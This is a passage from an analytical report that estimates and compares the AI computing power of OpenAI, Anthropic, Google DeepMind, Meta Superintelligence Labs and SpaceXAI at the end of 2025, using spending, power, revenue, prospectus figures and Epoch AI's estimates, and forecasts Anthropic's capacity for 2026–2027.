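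The price of computing power probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI's $24.5 billion, spread over 1.74 million H100e running around the clock, comes to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's $12.7 billion, spread over the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for it, comes to $1.22, about 24% less. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 that found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 for Nvidia chips on three-year contracts, so OpenAI's price is at the top of that range and Anthropic's is just below it.

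A discount of that size is believable. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips, while much of Anthropic's fleet is Trainiums and TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Amazon and Google presumably keep some of that saving but could pass the rest on to Anthropic.

The table adds these corrections one at a time.

| Basis for scaling | Ratio to OpenAI | Anthropic's computing power (H100e) |
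|---|---|---|
| Reported cloud spending in 2025 | 0.42 | 0.73 million |
| Same, with the prospectus figure for Anthropic | 0.45 | 0.78 million |
| Spending rates at the end of the year | 0.52 | 0.90 million |
| Same, with a price 24% lower for Anthropic | 0.68 | 1.19 million |
| Power | 0.74 | 1.28 million |

The 24% is the discount needed to reach Epoch AI's estimate, so the table can't confirm that estimate, but it does show that the spending and power figures are compatible if Anthropic paid moderately lower prices. Dividing Anthropic's year-end spending by the surveyed prices, without using OpenAI's fleet, gives 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e.

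Accounting for models sold through cloud companies probably doesn't help explain the gap. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their customers. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power. OpenAI didn't pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Taking that 10% out of Anthropic's spending would lower the spending ratio to about 0.38 and widen the gap.

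But a different definition of power could close much of the gap. OpenAI didn't have Anthropic's internal records, and its figure of 1.4 gigawatts could include cooling and other building loads. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that one of Anthropic's planned sites, in Louisiana, will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing power. If the same proportion applied to the 1.4 gigawatts, the IT power would be about 1.04 gigawatts. The power ratio would then be 0.55, which gives 0.95 million H100e. That is close to the 0.90 million from year-end spending, so Anthropic would hardly need a discount.

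### Epoch AI's estimate and Project Rainier

Epoch AI's own estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. It uses OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's power but corrects for the kinds of chips Anthropic uses:

computing power = IT power × (Trainium share × 754 + other chips' share × 977)

The two numbers are the H100e per megawatt of Trainium2s and of a mixture of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Trainium2s used 52% of the power. That gives an average of about 865 H100e per megawatt, 6% less than for OpenAI's fleet. This accounts for most of the difference between 1.19 million H100e and the 1.28 million from simple power scaling.

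The Trainium share is uncertain, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Total power affects the estimate much more. Epoch AI allows it to vary from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts because OpenAI may be biased and the figure may cover whole buildings. At 865 H100e per megawatt, that range alone gives 0.86 to 1.63 million H100e, nearly the full published interval. Power accounts for about four-fifths of the variance, according to the same formula for combining errors that was used for Microsoft.

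Epoch AI's estimate is therefore mostly OpenAI's estimate in a different unit, so the closeness of 1.19 and 1.28 million isn't independent support for either. 22V Research's figure for the start of 2026 was higher, at 2 gigawatts. If that was the power of whole sites, applying the Louisiana proportion would reduce it to about 1.5 gigawatts, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

Better evidence comes from Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic and filled with Trainium2s. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025. They were equivalent to 470,000 H100e and drew more than 600 megawatts. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably also served Anthropic, though perhaps not exclusively. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2s.

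This makes the revenue-based estimate of 0.63 million H100e hard to believe, since the two sites alone may have provided that much and Anthropic also rented large numbers of TPUs and Nvidia chips. The spending-based estimate of 0.73 million also looks too low, because it would leave at most 230,000 H100e for everything except Trainium.

Project Rainier is less useful for choosing between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100e. The midpoints of Epoch AI's inputs imply that Anthropic had about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2s and 650,000 H100e of other chips, and the campuses are evidence only for the Trainium2s. If Anthropic's IT power was 1.04 gigawatts and it used both campuses fully, less than 200 megawatts would remain for other chips, which seems too little. If it used only the Indiana campus, more than 400 megawatts would remain, which is quite possible.

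In April 2026, Anthropic said that it was using more than one million Trainium2s, or at least 660,000 H100e. These chips would draw about 870 megawatts, which is well within the estimate of 1.4 gigawatts, though some of them may have arrived after the end of 2025. The statement also implies that Anthropic was using at least 70% of the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon had deployed by early 2026.

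### Revenue as a guide to computing power in 2026

Two days before OpenAI's memo, Anthropic announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Scaling computing power in proportion to these revenues would put Anthropic's at about 1.2 times OpenAI's, although the same method put it at 0.36 times OpenAI's at the turn of the year.

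Anthropic's spending shows no sign that its computing power grew nearly that fast. Its compute expense rose only about 15% from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
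| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

(The expenses for 2025 and the first quarter are calculated from other figures in the prospectus and its first amendment.)

Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times its level a year earlier, while its compute expense was 4.3 times as high. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic would have had more than 12 gigawatts by then if its capacity had grown in proportion to revenue since December 2025. The newsletter Measured AI, which Parekh cites, projects 5 gigawatts for the end of 2026, still well above OpenAI's forecast.

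Revenue depends on how many customers pay, what they pay and how much of the computing power serves them. According to Epoch AI, most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, which bring in no revenue until the resulting model goes on sale. A lab can therefore increase its revenue quickly by releasing a popular model or moving chips from research to customers, without adding chips. Price cuts reduce the revenue from the same requests, which still take just as much computing power to serve. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

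OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people, many of them for free, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and paying subscribers. The two also recorded sales through cloud companies differently in 2025, so two labs with the same computing power and the same sales could have reported quite different revenues. Anthropic counted everything the customer paid and treated the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI counted only its own 20% of Microsoft's sales of its models.

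Spending is a better guide to computing power than revenue, but it became less reliable during 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of short-term rentals turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. Those rentals made up half of the third quarter's compute expense and were unusually costly. For three months, $5 billion would rent almost 1.9 million H100e at $1.22 per H100e-hour, but only about 500,000 at the roughly $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

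### The prospectus and OpenAI's forecasts

Published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus and amendments give its compute in dollars of spending and commitments, so they test OpenAI's gigawatt figures only indirectly. They do support OpenAI's claim that Anthropic was short of capacity. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic writes in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. The $5 billion of short-term rentals was a cost of that shortage.

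The commitments are enormous, but the totals are hard to interpret:

- Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion two days later.
- Anthropic's own total, in the amendment of November 2, was $895.4 billion.
- The next amendment, on November 10, raised that to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

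Much of the early disagreement came from the October filing, in which Anthropic left its overall total blank and gave several overlapping measures. Global Data Center Hub warns that readers can't simply add these measures together.

None of these totals would work as a basis for scaling. Some payments run until 2045, and some cover buildings and electricity for chips that Anthropic hasn't chosen yet. Commitments also grow long before capacity does. Fixed purchase commitments rose almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, while quarterly compute expense less than doubled. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the November total whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

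Current spending is more useful for checking OpenAI's forecast that Anthropic will have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $4.9 billion on computing apart from the short-term rentals. At the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour that SemiAnalysis found in 2025, this would pay for 1.4 to 1.7 million H100e. If the short-term rentals cost as much as SpaceX's contract with Google, they added another 500,000. Together, these 1.9 to 2.2 million H100e would need about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts on average over the quarter. Anthropic would have to add between a fifth and a half to that capacity to reach 3 gigawatts by December, and at least double it to reach Measured AI's figure of 5 gigawatts.

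Adding up the announced deals gives a slightly higher figure. Anthropic expects nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2s and Trainium3s from Amazon to come online by the end of 2026. If all of that is new, the total rises from 1.4 gigawatts to about 2.4, and the chips rented from SpaceX add perhaps 0.4. Anthropic is also leasing more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, which had begun to arrive by August and will keep arriving well into 2027. If even a quarter of that capacity arrives by December, the total would be just over 3 gigawatts, not counting anything new from Microsoft or other suppliers. Anthropic therefore seems very likely to reach the lower end of OpenAI's forecast, and quite possibly the upper end.

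For 2027, the best evidence in the filings is the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If SpaceX receives $15 billion for about 380,000 H100e and the rest buys computing power at 2025 contract prices, Anthropic could run an average of 4.4 to 5.3 million H100e over those 12 months. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, a reasonable figure for a mixture of newer chips, that is 4.4 to 5.3 gigawatts around the end of March 2027. Steady growth between the midpoints of OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 would put Anthropic at about 4.2 gigawatts on that date.

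That calculation probably overestimates how much capacity the money buys, because some of the $70.7 billion pays for buildings and power, and rental prices may have risen since 2025. But the sum covers only what Anthropic had already agreed to pay, and Anthropic has kept signing new deals. Measured AI expects Anthropic to have 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027, about a quarter more than the midpoint of OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI made its forecast before Anthropic began renting from SpaceX in May 2026 and before most of the commitments in the prospectus, so it would probably be too low even if OpenAI had tried to be fair.

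## The share of Google's and Meta's chips that their AI labs use

Chip ownership figures understate the computing power of labs that rent their chips, such as Anthropic, and overstate that of labs that use only part of a parent company's chips. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with Google Cloud's customers and with products such as Search, YouTube and advertising. Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates, counting all of the parent company's chips as the lab's would overstate computing power by a factor of 2.3 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and about 3 for DeepMind.

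### From Google's fleet to DeepMind's

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, subtracts those that weren't yet running, and estimates how much of the rest DeepMind used for research, training and serving its models. It makes that estimate separately for Google Cloud and for Google's internal uses.

| Step | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25 to 5.85 million |
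| Share of them running | 69% | 55% to 88% |
| Chips running (H100e) | 3.42 million | 2.62 to 4.55 million |
| Google Cloud's share of running chips | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20% to 61% |
| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40% to 81% |
| DeepMind's share of all running chips | 46% | 32% to 67% |
| DeepMind's computing power (H100e) | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |

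The central estimates multiply out as follows:

DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind's computing power = 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100e

Google's 69% comes from the deployment lag. If a fleet grows steadily by a factor of *g* each year and new chips take *t* years to start running, the share running is g^(−t). Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so a three-month lag gives 72%. Meta's grew 2.8-fold, which gives 77%. Epoch AI's figures are slightly lower, at 69% and 74%, presumably because both companies bought more heavily late in the year.

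Google's lag may be shorter than a quarter. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said at a conference that the company matches chip deliveries to finished buildings so that inventory doesn't wait in warehouses for months (Alphabet, 2026). With a lag of half a quarter, about 87% of the fleet would have been running, and DeepMind's share would be about 2 million H100e.

The even split between Cloud and everything else also comes from Ashkenazi. She expected Cloud to get around half of Google's computing capacity in 2025, and on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) she forecast that it would get "just over half of our ML compute" (machine-learning computing) in 2026. She gave that forecast while explaining how Alphabet allocates its capital expenditure, so "half" might describe new capacity rather than total capacity. Epoch AI notes that it is also unclear whether Google measures the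 split in power, dollars or computing speed.

Google does not disclose DeepMind's share of either half. Google Cloud's half includes the chips that serve Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, to businesses. Epoch AI doubts that these chips exceeded 1 million H100e. Google ranked behind Anthropic and OpenAI among business customers, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all of its business customers.

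That argument could support a figure lower than 35%, or about 600,000 H100e. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e in total and spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so its customers probably used less than 600,000. If Gemini's business customers used less than Anthropic's, 35% is too high. But a company's market rank doesn't show how much computing its customers need, and Alphabet said Gemini was handling more than 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute for outside developers. Using 20% instead of 35% would lower DeepMind's total to 1.32 million H100e.

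### Alphabet's research costs compared with OpenAI's

To check the internal half, Epoch AI compares DeepMind with OpenAI. Alphabet reports an expense category called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research and development. These expenses came to $16.76 billion in 2025, or 88% of the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, also place the cost of training Gemini in this category and not in Google Cloud's accounts.

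OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100e for research and training. Simple proportional scaling gives:

870,000 × 16.76 ÷ 19 = 770,000 H100e for DeepMind's research

The same spending buys DeepMind more computing power than OpenAI, because DeepMind mostly uses Google's cheaper TPUs and pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company. Epoch AI thinks its cost may be under $1 per H100e-hour, less than half of what Nvidia chips cost in the cloud. If DeepMind spent the same fraction of its budget on computing as OpenAI, it would have had considerably more than 770,000 H100e. But with cheaper chips, computing could have taken a smaller share of the budget and salaries a larger one. Spending 30% of the $16.76 billion on computing at $1 an hour would pay for about 570,000 H100e, while spending half of it at 80 cents an hour would pay for 1.2 million.

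Two other problems make the scaled figure too high. Alphabet's category includes some philanthropy, legal costs and other corporate expenses. Spending in that category also grew by about 60% in 2025, while OpenAI's cloud spending grew by 140%, so the ratio at the end of the year was probably below 88%. Epoch AI concludes only that DeepMind used "on the order of" 1 million H100e for research, and treats this as weak evidence.

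DeepMind's share of the internal half may be above 57%, even if its research uses only the lower figure of 770,000 H100e. A 57% share would give DeepMind about 975,000 H100e for research and for serving consumers. Subtracting research leaves only about 200,000 to run AI answers in Search and the Gemini app, which had 750 million monthly users. OpenAI used more than four times as much to serve about a billion users, though its total included business customers. Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, according to Alphabet, so 200,000 is possible, but it looks low.

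### SemiAnalysis's 40%

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of Google's computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that this figure includes research, and points out that it is hard to reconcile with Google's even split between Google Cloud and internal uses. Training isn't part of Google Cloud, so it would take 40 of the 50 percentage points available for internal uses. The remaining 10 points, about 340,000 H100e, would have to cover consumer Gemini, advertising, YouTube recommendations, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

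Epoch AI's central estimate leaves about 830,000 H100e for Meta's recommendation and advertising systems, and Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's. If Google's systems needed as much compute, they and training together would take about 2.2 million H100e, well above the 1.7 million in the half of its chips that Google uses internally.

Google may be measuring "half" in dollars rather than computing power. It uses mostly TPUs internally. If all its Nvidia chips are in the Cloud half and TPUs cost half as much per H100e as Nvidia chips, the internal half would contain about 62% of the computing power, leaving 22 percentage points after training instead of 10. DeepMind's overall share would rise only from 46% to 49%, so this ambiguity matters more for judging SemiAnalysis's figure than for the final estimate.

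Evidence about 2026 is contradictory. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for computing capacity, but he did not say what share it receives (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). Two months earlier, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) argued that Google Cloud had won the internal contest for chips. It estimates that Google is selling Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to those it rents out. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that Google's own researchers are queueing for the remaining capacity.

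Both accounts could be true, since DeepMind can have first claim on a shrinking share of Google's chips. Assigning every TPU to Google was reasonable through 2025, but it will overstate the number Google owns once Anthropic has bought many of them.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

For Meta, Epoch AI applies a single share to the running fleet and adds a small amount of rented capacity:

1.72 million × 0.52 + 0.09 million = 0.98 million H100e

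The full simulation gives 996,000, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million. The lab's share is very uncertain, with an interval of roughly 33% to 80%.

Meta's statements do little to narrow down its AI lab's share of its chips. Early in 2025, the company said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes recommendation systems, and not to generative AI. Generative AI could still get more than half of the AI spending, because core spending also includes things other than AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of capital expenditure goes to AI and the core business gets 51% of the total. The 30% that isn't for AI counts toward the core business, so recommendation systems get only 21%. That leaves 49% for generative AI, which is 70% of the AI spending.

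Meta also made that statement before it began hiring top researchers at great expense in mid-2025. Zuckerberg then promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", which suggests a higher share, but he gave no number. Outside estimates put the lab's share at around half. Some analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the computing power Meta added that year to the lab. Epoch AI calls its own range "pretty rough", which seems fair.

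Meta rented little of its compute in 2025, but that share may grow. Its reported cloud contracts will total $7 billion to $8 billion a year when fully running. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that the largest contract with confirmed terms had barely begun by early 2026. Meta provided no more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue at that time, so it was paying at most about $800 million a year, compared with $2.3 billion when the contract is fully running. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, all the contracts together would eventually rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Meta's owned fleet would then no longer be an upper limit on the compute its lab could use.

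### What sets the width of the ranges

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes its estimates for these two labs as especially uncertain. The table shows, in millions of H100e, how much of each range would remain if one uncertain input were fixed at its central value.

| Lab | Published interval | With the lab's share known | With the running fleet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.01 to 2.55 | 1.21 to 2.09 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
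| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61 to 1.64 | 0.77 to 1.28 | 0.66 to 1.48 |

By the formula for combining errors used earlier for Microsoft, the lab's share of its company's chips accounts for about 63% of the variance in the DeepMind estimate and 71% in the estimate for Meta's lab. The number of chips owned accounts for only 12% and 15%, and the deployment lag accounts for the rest. Better data on chip sales would therefore improve either estimate only slightly. For example, an exact count of Google's chips would reduce the uncertainty in the DeepMind estimate from a factor of 1.59 to a factor of 1.55.

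The estimates for the end of 2024 are weaker still. Epoch AI puts DeepMind at 420,000 H100e (214,000 to 775,000) and Meta's lab at 248,000 (124,000 to 480,000). Google hadn't disclosed Cloud's share for that year, so Epoch AI extended its 2025 range for DeepMind backward and widened it, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models, so its lab's share is unlikely to have been below 20%. The central figures imply that both labs roughly quadrupled their computing power in 2025, but that growth rate depends on two guessed shares.

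### The ranking of the five labs

| Lab | Computing power used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

(When it announced the data, Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000, which doesn't change the order.)

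Google owned nearly three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, yet its lab, DeepMind, ranks second to OpenAI. That order is very uncertain. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI with 51% of Google's running chips instead of 46%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in that share. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind was ahead.

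Meta's lab is much less likely to have led in compute. It would have needed about 96% of Meta's running chips to match OpenAI and 64% to match Anthropic. By the same calculation, it had roughly a 5% chance of being ahead of OpenAI and a 30% chance of being ahead of Anthropic.

The comparison also counts the labs' chips differently. DeepMind's and Anthropic's totals include the chips that serve their models through cloud companies, while OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks these could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Including them would bring it to as much as 2.2 million H100e, and DeepMind would have needed 64% of Google's running chips to match that.

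### The rest of the world's computing power

The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its later figures support this. Assuming a one-quarter deployment lag, the five labs used 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e running worldwide.

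A longer lag brings the labs' share closer to half. With a lag of two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million, but Google and Meta also had fewer chips in operation. Lowering their running shares to 55% and 62% reduces the five labs' total to 5.7 million, or 47% of the world total. Adding the most that Microsoft might have used to serve OpenAI's models raises the share to about 51%. The labs therefore probably used less than half, but they could have used slightly more than half if the rollout was slow and their use is defined broadly.

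Google and Meta used much of the remainder for advertising, recommendations and Google's rentals to companies other than these labs. According to Epoch AI, other likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies running freely available models, and groups working on AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the running total, assuming a one-quarter lag. Epoch AI thinks both were growing faster than the industry, which would raise their share. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.
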